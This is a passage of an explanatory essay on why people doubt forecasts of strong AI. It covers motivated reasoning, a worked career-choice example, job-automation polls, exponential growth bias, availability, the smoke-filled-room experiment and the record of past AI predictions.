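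None of the experiments described here measured both how much AI frightened people and how likely they thought strong AI was. A direct test would give everyone the same evidence that strong AI is coming, then tell half of them that it might cure diseases and the other half that it might kill everyone. If fear produces denial, the people who read about extinction should rate strong AI as less likely, and the drop should be largest among those who report the most fear.

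## How do personal stakes affect judgement?

Someone who accepts a forecast of strong AI may have to change her plans for her career, her retirement and her children's education, and perhaps her idea of what makes people valuable, even if the forecast doesn't frighten her. People tend to look harder for flaws in evidence when they would lose something by accepting its conclusion. Many also believe they need more proof before acting on a forecast with such large consequences, which is usually a mistake.

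### A choice at 35

Suppose Maria, a 35-year-old office manager, is deciding in 2026 whether to become an architect. The training takes seven years and would cost her $150,000 in fees and lost pay. It would then raise her pay by $20,000 a year from the age of 42 until she retires at 67. Alternatively, a two-year course in technical drawing would cost $30,000 and raise her pay by $12,000 a year from the age of 37. Ignoring interest, architecture would leave her $350,000 better off and technical drawing $330,000.

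Now suppose there is a 40% chance that strong AI arrives in 2045, when she is 54, and wipes out the extra pay from either qualification. (The answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.)

| Maria's net gain | No strong AI | Strong AI in 2045 | Average at a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | $350,000 | $90,000 | $246,000 |
| Technical drawing | $330,000 | $174,000 | $268,000 |

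On these figures, technical drawing is the better choice financially whenever the chance of strong AI is above about 19%. The possibility of strong AI could therefore change Maria's decision even if she thinks it unlikely. She may still choose architecture because she would love the work, but at a financial cost.

Maria's 72-year-old neighbour can easily accept the same 40% forecast. He has a pension and no plans for 2045, so he loses nothing if he believes it and very little if he wrongly dismisses it. Maria has much more reason than he does both to find out whether 40% is right and to hope that it is too high.

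Maria can at least choose between two courses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites research that identified about 6.1 million American workers who are heavily exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Many do clerical work, about 86% are women, and they tend to have few transferable skills and little or no savings.

Personal stakes can also be social or emotional. If Maria tells her friends that she gave up architecture because of AI, they may think she has fallen for hype, but they won't think less of her if she says the fees were too high. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* argues that many critics reject strong AI because they want the human mind to be special, or hope that the soul survives the body. The essay doesn't measure these motives. People who believe in souls can still accept the forecast, since a machine could do an architect's work without having a soul.

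### "Can I believe it?" and "Must I believe it?"

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. In a review of the research, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguishes wanting to be right from wanting a particular answer. People who want to be right think more carefully. For example, people make fewer of certain errors if they know, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify their judgements to others. People who want a particular answer search their memories for facts and rules that support it, without realising that they would have remembered different ones if they had wanted the opposite answer. But they can't believe whatever they like, because they still need a case that looks reasonable to them.

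In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Among men, caffeine consumption made no such difference. If heavy consumers had doubted the article just because they already thought caffeine was safe, the men among them should have doubted it too.

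In a later experiment, readers who felt threatened by a study of caffeine rated its methods as weaker than other readers did, but could still tell its strong points from its weak ones. If people treat forecasts of strong AI the same way, we should expect those with much to lose to give lower probabilities than others who see the same evidence, but not to ignore the evidence altogether.

People's wishes can also affect how they interpret a probability. Kunda suggests that someone may describe a 60% chance as "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely", depending on which description she prefers. Maria could accept the 40%, call it "probably not", and plan as if the chance were zero.

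The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes how people apply different standards to a claim depending on whether they want it to be true. If they do, they ask "Can I believe this?" and accept it on a little supporting evidence, but if they want it to be false, they ask "Must I believe this?" and reject it for almost any flaw.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this on 44 students with a logic puzzle that about 80% of people usually fail. Each student first learned from a questionnaire whether their emotions were highly changeable. Some then considered the claim that, in a group of monks and rabbis, every man with low emotional changeability had died early. Others considered the same claim about men with high changeability.

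Each student saw four cards, each representing one man, with his changeability on one side and his age at death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". The students had to pick the two cards that would test a claim, for example that men with low changeability die early. The right cards for that claim are "low" and "late death", because only a man with low changeability who died late would disprove it. Most people overlook the "late death" card. Among students whose own type was supposed to die early, 46% (about 11 of 24) chose correctly, compared with 10% (2 of 20) of the others. With so few students, the true difference could be much smaller or larger, although a second experiment with a threatening stereotype also found a large one.

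The students who disliked the claim reasoned better. Maria may likewise find real flaws in a forecast because she dislikes it. She goes wrong only if an article quoting one expert is then enough to convince her that architects are safe. A probability is also harder to refute than a claim about every monk. One monk who died late disproves that claim, but a bad prediction from 2016, or a chatbot that can't count the windows in a drawing, should lower her 40% only somewhat.

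A personal stake can also make people more open to good arguments. Kunda describes experiments in which students read arguments for unwelcome policies such as higher tuition fees. Students who expected the policy to affect them were more persuaded by strong arguments, and less persuaded by weak ones, than other students were. She points out that the affected students may still have been biased, since most of these experiments didn't compare them with people who wanted the policy.

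In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan warns against the circular argument that someone must hold a belief because it is useful to her, when the only evidence is that it is useful to her. If Maria doubts the forecast, we can't infer that her career plans are the reason, because she might have been persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor. To test for a motive, a researcher could give would-be architects and would-be nurses the same evidence about AI, then tell half of each group that AI threatens architects and the other half that it threatens nurses.

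### Other people's jobs

People seem to think machines are more likely to take other people's jobs than their own. *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 2,001 Americans from the summer of 2015. In it, 65% thought robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work currently done by humans within 50 years, but 80% of workers thought their own job would definitely or probably still exist "in its current form". Only 11% were concerned that their employer might replace people with machines, while 26% were concerned about losing their job because of bad management.

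Between 53% and 63% of workers, depending on where they worked, expected machines to take over much human work. At least about 40% must have expected both this and that their own job would survive unchanged. Any one of them could be right, but they can't all be if machines take over enough jobs. If machines took over half of all jobs, at most half of workers could keep theirs in its current form.

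Recent polls, including the Quinnipiac poll described earlier, find a similar gap. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* reports on two Gallup surveys. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* covers a poll of just over 2,500 working-class voters conducted for the campaign group Working Families Power.

| Source | Jobs in general | One's own job |
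|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 30% of workers fear AI may make theirs obsolete |
| dpa-AFX, 2026 | Nearly 80% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs within a decade | 27% of workers fear technology will soon make theirs obsolete |
| Common Dreams | 73% worry about AI causing job losses in the US | 62% worry about AI affecting them or people close to them |

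A worker can, without contradiction, expect fewer jobs overall and still expect to keep her own. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. When Gallup asked workers whether technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years, only 18% said yes, up from 15% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The questions also cover different periods, and a worker who thinks her job is safe for the next five years may not think it is safe for the next 20.

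Her confidence may also come from experience. When Gallup asked people who had been laid off why they lost their jobs, only 1% named AI or automation as the main reason. Workers also know the awkward parts of their own jobs, such as a client who changes his mind every week, and may imagine that other jobs are simpler. If so, they could be right about their own work and too quick to assume that everyone else's can be automated. We can't tell from the gap in the polls which of the two beliefs is wrong.

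Workers don't seem to be simply denying the threat from AI, since those closest to it worry more. Gallup found that frequent users of AI are more likely to fear losing their jobs to it. Among college graduates, fear of becoming obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 25% in 2026, according to dpa-AFX. It is also higher among workers under 45 (34%) than among older ones (19%), who have fewer working years left to lose. Wishful thinking may still keep these figures lower than they would otherwise be.

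The size of the gap also depends heavily on the poll. The Center Square (2026) reports that about 70% of 2,585 registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs. That is more than twice Quinnipiac's 30% and about the same as the share who expect fewer jobs in general. Quinnipiac asked only people with jobs, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

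### What one's group believes

Kahan is best known for his work on identity-protective cognition, the tendency to dismiss evidence when accepting it would set a person against her group. He reasons that an ordinary voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she can lose friends if she disagrees with them. She therefore has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right.

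In his most famous experiment, which he and colleagues published in 2017, 1,111 Americans looked at a table of results. Some saw figures for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the non-users, even though 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw a similar table labelled as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

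People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did much better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't. Kahan concluded that people use their reasoning skills to defend their side.

This result has not replicated well. In a 2023 paper, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested a large random sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The simpler finding, that people answer more accurately when the right answer suits their side, has held up better. But it may not be evidence of motivated reasoning, because someone who already has good reason to think gun bans reduce crime may reasonably distrust a table that suggests the opposite.

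Identity also seems to matter only for certain topics. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 2017 that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over climate change and human evolution, but not over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. AI may be moving from the second group to the first. Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to think it is advancing too quickly, but a Quinnipiac University poll found in March 2026 that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about it. This difference in concern doesn't show that the parties disagree about when strong AI will arrive.

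Maria also differs from Kahan's voter. Her opinion won't affect when strong AI arrives either, but it will affect which course she takes. If she chooses architecture to keep her friends' respect and strong AI arrives in 2045, she ends up $84,000 worse off than if she had chosen technical drawing. Identity protection should therefore be weaker when someone has to make her own decision than when a pollster asks for her opinion.

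### Do high stakes call for more proof?

Maria might say, "This would change my whole life, so I'd have to be sure before I believed it." Some philosophers defend a similar-sounding principle. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley argues that whether a person knows something can depend on what she stands to lose if she is wrong. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a related view, that a person knows something only if it is probable enough for her to act on.

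In Stanley's main example, a woman wants to pay in a cheque on a Friday afternoon. The queue is long, and she remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. Suppose queuing would take $5 worth of her time and there is a 3% chance the bank has changed its hours. If a late deposit would cost her $20, coming back tomorrow has an expected loss of 60 cents, so she should go home. If it would make her miss a mortgage payment and cost her $1,000, the expected loss is $30, so she should queue. On Stanley's view, she knows in the first case that the bank will be open tomorrow, but in the second she doesn't, although her memory is equally good in both.

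Many philosophers disagree. They say she knows the same thing in both cases, and the mortgage only makes it wise to double-check. When David Rose and colleagues gave stories like this to people in more than a dozen countries, the stakes had little or no effect on whether people said the character knew.

Even if Stanley is right, his view doesn't help Maria. High stakes make it harder for her to know either that strong AI will arrive by 2045 or that it won't, and she has to assume it won't if she expects to work as an architect until 2058. With a 40% chance of strong AI, she knows neither. The stakes also don't change the 40%, because they aren't evidence about AI.

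Decision theory gives her a better way to use the stakes. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ if strong AI arrives. If the chance of that is $p$, the precaution pays on average when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose Maria chooses architecture anyway, but can spend $2,000 on keeping up a second qualification in a skilled manual trade. If the qualification would save her $5,000 if strong AI arrives, it is worth the money only if the chance of that is above 40%. If it would save her ten times as much, $50,000, the chance needs to be only a tenth as high, or above 4%.

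Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that strong AI is coming, and she can spend $2,000 to prepare for it, with $50,000 at stake. She can reasonably refuse to say "strong AI is coming" until she is 95% sure. But if she also refuses to spend the $2,000 until she is willing to say it, she confuses the standard for making a claim with the standard for acting. Her refusal to spend saves her $2,000 but costs her $20,000 on average.

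Campaigners can make the opposite mistake of thinking that strong AI must be likely because a precaution is worth taking. A precaution can be worth taking at a probability of 4%, but that doesn't show the probability is above 4%. And if $L$ is large enough, as when someone counts every future human life, the formula makes almost any precaution worth taking at almost any probability. It then matters where the probability came from and whether the precaution could itself do harm. If Maria gave up architecture and strong AI never came, she would lose $20,000 and a career she wanted, which is why her threshold for that decision was 19% and not 4%.

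People may also feel they owe it to someone else to believe a hopeful forecast. A mother whose son is training as an accountant might think that a loyal parent would believe in his future. *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning*, a study of how lay people think about such cases, notes that Americans tend to think they can control what they believe, while cognitive scientists generally think they can't. The mother can encourage her son without changing her estimate, and an honest estimate may be more useful to him than optimism.

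### When people want the forecast to be true

Personal stakes can raise or lower someone's estimate. An engineer with shares in an AI company becomes richer if investors expect strong AI soon, which may make her too ready to accept an early date. If she also expects the company's systems to replace programmers, she has a reason to hope for a late one. An investor wants the AI boom to continue if he has bet on chipmakers, and to end if he has bet against them. Someone with an incurable disease may accept an early date because she needs strong AI to arrive in time to find a cure.

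Campaigners have mixed motives too. Someone who has left a good job to warn people about AI would look foolish if it stopped improving, and her organisation would probably lose donations, but she may also hope that she is wrong. A professor who has argued for thirty years that neural networks can't reason also has a reputation to protect. Each would do well to ask "Must I believe this?" about the forecast they want to be true.

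## What makes the forecast hard to believe even without fear?

Maria's 72-year-old neighbour has nothing to lose if strong AI arrives in 2045, and the idea may not frighten him, but he can still find it hard to believe. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate quantities that keep doubling, judge likelihood by what they can remember or imagine, and take their cue from how calm others seem. Psychologists have seldom tested these tendencies on forecasts about AI, and some of the tendencies make people more likely to believe in strong AI.

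### Doublings and straight lines

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so if the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half the right answer.

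Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe such guesses with a simple model. If a series really grows by a factor of $e^b$ at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

$$\alpha e^{\beta b},$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 or a little more and $\beta$ is usually below 0.2. For the pollution index, $b=1$. Someone with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and arrives at about 400.

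METR's estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons range from seven months to under four. Suppose a system can do one-hour tasks today and its horizon doubles every four months. Someone who expects the first year's gain of seven hours to repeat each year will soon greatly underestimate the system's horizon.

| Years from now | Doubling every four months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
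| 1 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 | 512 hours | 22 hours |

On the straight line, the system wouldn't reach 512 hours until 2099.

People make this mistake even when they are paid for accurate answers about compound growth. The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff tested a representative sample of Americans this way and estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether. In a later experiment, they found that people were also too confident in their answers. Participants offered an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet that didn't help them.

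Covid-19 let researchers study the mistake outside the laboratory. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans in March 2020 how many cases the country had had on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar) found a larger bias in countries where the epidemic was further along, so living through rapid growth doesn't seem to correct the bias.

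People's guesses about exponential growth depend heavily on how the growth is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked people how many cases there would be after 30 days, starting from 974. When the growth was given as 26% a day, the median guess was 15,000, and the right answer was 999,253. When it was given as doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate, the median guess was 256,000. Logarithmic charts, on which steady doubling makes a straight line, help even more. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), guesses based on such charts were close to the right answer. AI researchers often quote doubling times and use logarithmic charts, so their readers may underestimate progress less than the pollution experiment suggests.

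Readers may still miss the importance of a change in the doubling time. Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases would be avoided if growth slowed from 26% a day to 9%. The median guess was 8,600, but the correct answer was 986,330. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that most people's guesses were even lower than the number implied by their own answers to the two separate growth questions. Over three years, a time horizon grows 35-fold if it doubles every seven months and 512-fold if it doubles every four. A newspaper reader who learns that the doubling time has dropped by those three months may think little has changed.

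The basic finding doesn't depend on the 1975 experiment. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that the experiment's design was flawed and that researchers kept citing it anyway. However, in a later study of 521 people, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that participants extended straight-line trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth in noisy data.

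In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner tested the idea on AI with several hundred Americans. They concluded that people underestimate AI because they misjudge exponential growth, but also that people reject unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they have predicted the rate of growth themselves. Better arithmetic would therefore not persuade everyone. The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, Meikle says that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

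Misjudged growth can't fully explain why the public expects slower progress than experts do. Even if AI improved each year by only the amount that the public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected for 2026, it would reach eight-hour tasks in 2029, well before their median answer of 2037. The same calculation for the experts gives 2028, but their answer was 2030, so both groups' answers imply a slowdown.

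Expecting growth to slow can be reasonable, even though a guess in the pollution experiment counted as wrong if it didn't continue the pattern. Real growth usually levels off. The United States had about 200,000 Covid cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, every American would have caught the virus by early May, when the actual count was about 1.2 million.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth was already over. They published in February. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November counts against them, although they meant to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* calls people's repeated failure to foresee AI progress "exponential blindness",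 and cites as an example a University of Pennsylvania preprint that questioned METR's trend. That seems unfair, because someone who fits an S-curve understands exponential growth and thinks it will stop. Even *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which suggests that people are misjudging AI's exponential growth, says that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

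### Memories and films

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, probably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

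Strong AI hasn't arrived yet, so the neighbour has to imagine it. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a made-up disease. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, but those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought it less likely than did students who had only read the description. Asking the neighbour to picture a machine that can do practically all mental work could also make it seem less likely, because it is hard to know what to picture.

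Films make killer robots much easier to picture. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a notable share of people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when answering open-ended questions about AI. Many of them knew little about how AI works. If a disease seems more likely when people can easily picture it, a killer robot should too.

But films can also make strong AI harder to take seriously. PauseAI says that people laughed when someone first brought up extinction from AI at the White House, and that fear of ridicule makes others reluctant to raise it. It also suggests that films teach us to expect a hero who outwits the machine in the end. People whose picture of strong AI comes from films may also see hardly any walking metal robots around them and conclude that it is a long way off.

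Polls suggest that films do more to raise belief than to lower it. About half of Americans told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, and few of them can have got the idea from research papers. But news reports and company bosses have been saying similar things, so we can't tell how much of this belief comes from films. I don't know whether films also make people more willing to believe in dangerous machines in general but less willing to believe a researcher who attaches a date to them.

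Real events can also make AI seem more capable than it is. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* argues that a system's most impressive results spread widely while its ordinary failures don't, which inflates expectations. Far more people will have heard that Claude may have proved the Riemann hypothesis than that leading models failed at Epoch AI's office work. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, people expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs within six to ten years but disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. Availability may partly explain the difference, since the makers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, had recently shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

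### An event decades away

People think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. In a 1998 study, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students to describe ordinary activities that would happen either soon or in a year. A student might describe reading a science fiction book as "flipping pages" if it was planned for tomorrow, but as "broadening my horizons" if it was planned for next year. In later experiments by Cheryl Wakslak and Trope, people who had been thinking abstractly judged events less likely than people who had been thinking about concrete details. Together, these results suggest that strong AI might seem less likely just because it is decades away.

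The length of the period could easily outweigh this effect. A yearly chance of only 1% adds up to 52% over the 74 years to 2100. But people are bad at adding up small chances. In 1978, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that the chance of dying on a single car journey was about 1 in 3.5 million, and others that this came to about 1 in 100 over a lifetime of driving. In the first group, 10% said they would wear a seat belt more often, compared with 39% in the second. The neighbour may be right to think that strong AI won't arrive this year or next, and still be wrong to conclude that it won't arrive this century.

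The phrase "before 2100" may make the forecast harder to believe, because people can mistake 2100 for the expected date. A 50-year-old would be 124 in 2100, so she may think the forecast is about a world she will never see. But the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a roughly 40% chance of strong AI by 2050, when she would be 74.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares strong AI to an alien spaceship that astronomers have spotted and expect to land in thirty years. Nobody would wait until year 29 to think about it. The comparison is a good reply to people who accept the forecast and see no hurry, but it doesn't help with people who doubt the forecast, because it assumes that astronomers have already seen the ship.

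### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each of the three had acted as they would have alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke was

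$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%.$$

Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Everyone tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, so they all saw people who looked calm.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, builds an argument on this experiment:

1. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But people leave when they hear an alarm and often stay when they see smoke.
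2. An alarm must therefore do something other than provide evidence. It lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.
3. Signs that AGI is near will always be open to argument, as smoke is. When a computer wins at chess or Go, people can say that the game turned out to be easier than they thought.
4. So there will be no moment before AGI arrives when everyone agrees that it is time to act.

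The second step is the weakest. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people leave because schools drill them to from childhood. What the students said afterwards also fits poorly with his view that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. Most of the students who hadn't reported the smoke told Latané and Darley they had decided it wasn't from a fire. They thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested "truth gas". The others' calm seems to have changed what these students believed, or at least what they were willing to say they had believed.

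This makes the experiment more relevant to belief in strong AI. If the neighbour's friends, his bank and his newspaper all carry on as if nothing will change, he may reasonably take that as evidence that nothing will. But their behaviour is poor evidence if they are all relying on each other in the same way.

The comparison fitted 2017 better than it fits today. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel around then where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, and the two who may have disagreed kept quiet. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a slower pace, and OpenAI's president had said he thought AGI was here. Grace (2021), the lead researcher at AI Impacts, takes Yudkowsky to mean that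 no development will make alarm about AGI "socially acceptable instead of embarrassing". Yudkowsky now looks mostly wrong on that point, although he was right that people would still be arguing about the signs.

The people giving the warnings also send a mixed message, because most of them are still building AI. To the neighbour, they are like a man who shouts "fire" and then sits down to finish a questionnaire. The neighbour might conclude that there can't be much of a fire, or that the man has a reason to stay.

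Dreksler and colleagues found that the public overestimates how likely others think AI with subjective experience is. The median member of the public gave it a 30% chance by 2034, and the median researcher 25%. Asked to guess these figures, the public typically said 40% for the public and 50% for researchers. If people were hiding their belief in advanced AI as the students hid their worry, we would expect these guesses to be too low. Subjective experience isn't the same as strong AI, but the result is a reason to doubt that people reject the forecast because they think everyone else does.

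### Hearing "50% by 2047"

The best-known figure from the AI Impacts surveys, an even chance of HLMI by 2047, is easy to misunderstand. Even "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" confuses people who hear such forecasts every day. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what the phrase meant, many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. New York was the only city where most people gave the standard answer, that it rains on about three in ten days with such a forecast. A listener might similarly think that HLMI will be half finished by 2047, or that half of researchers expect it by then.

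A forecast of "fifty percent" is especially easy to misread. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 1999 that people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Someone who uses the phrase this way may take a 50% chance of strong AI by 2047 to mean that nobody knows, even though it is a much stronger claim than a 50% chance by 2200.

Other listeners will forget the probability and remember the year. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) found across 16 studies that people care a lot about whether a prediction is almost exactly right and much less about how wrong it is otherwise. Such listeners would judge a forecaster who names 2047 and misses by three years almost as harshly as one who misses by thirty. A forecast that spreads its probability over many decades can't be exactly right about the year.

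People also tend to prefer a narrow range to a wide one, even when only the wide one is correct. In the 1990s, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to compare estimates of $18–20 billion and $20–40 billion for US federal spending on education. The true figure was $22.5 billion, but most people preferred the first estimate. A pundit who says "2031" may therefore sound better informed than the institute's experts, whose middle range for AGI runs from 2039 to 2065.

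Experts don't always lose much trust by admitting uncertainty. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, adding a numerical range to figures such as unemployment only slightly reduced people's trust in them. Those figures described the present, though, and people may accept a range of a few percent more easily than one of 26 years.

Forecasts that keep changing also make forecasters look ignorant. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the Metaculus date for general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. A listener who sees the date move 16 years in two years has good reason not to rely on the exact date.

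He would be wrong to infer that strong AI must be far away. Yudkowsky points out that to know AGI is decades off, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, though the book's website gives the figure as a thousand years. They flew two years later. Such stories are chosen because the pessimists were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often pessimists are right.

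A forecaster can also be unsure of the date but sure of the century. If she spreads all her probability evenly over the years from 2030 to 2099, she can't say in which decade strong AI will arrive, but she is certain that it will arrive before 2100. If she spreads it evenly over the years from 2030 to 2229 instead, she gives strong AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2100.

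## Is it reasonable for a non-expert to distrust these forecasts?

A non-expert has good reason to distrust any exact date for strong AI and to give little weight to what AI companies say about it. Researchers have been badly wrong before, and many of today's forecasters benefit if people believe them. But this distrust is a much better reason to put the chance of strong AI before 2100 at a quarter or a third than at 3%.

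### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

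Muehlhauser (2016) read these predictions in their original context for Open Philanthropy. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate it in retelling. Simon may not have meant strong AI in his sentence from 1960. It comes from a passage about economics, in which he also said that people would keep their advantage in rough manual work, driving earth-moving equipment and some face-to-face services.

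The most embarrassing quotation may be false. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but he denied having said it. The same article calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months at a time, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Most early researchers never published a date for human-level AI. The best evidence of their views is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Human-level machines were expected within 20 years by 27%, in 20 to 50 years by 32%, and in more than 50 years by 42%. Unless strong AI already existed in 2022, nearly six in ten were wrong. In 2013 MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky helped found, credited the largest group with a good forecast, but admitted that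 "more than 50 years" could mean several decades or several thousand years.

A layperson who doubted the optimists in the 1960s would have been right, but would have had trouble telling good critics from bad ones. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's theorem ruled out intelligent machines, much as Penrose did later. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the programming methods of the day would not produce human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks that Taube argued badly and that Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did, so a layperson who relied on them to judge their critics would have ignored him.

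### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, strong AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put strong AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes the predictor's work seem important, but nobody can show that she was wrong until her career is nearly over. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering of expert predictions weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

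Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that they misread a column in their spreadsheet, taking a record of how each person had reached a prediction for a record of who was an expert. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong counted again.

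| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong still saw a cluster in every group but the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". Muehlhauser also found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in a trimmed version of the collection came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews.

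The joke is also historically inaccurate. The collection contains only three published predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. Researchers had learned from the failures of the 1960s, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn their colleagues what would happen if expectations rose too high.

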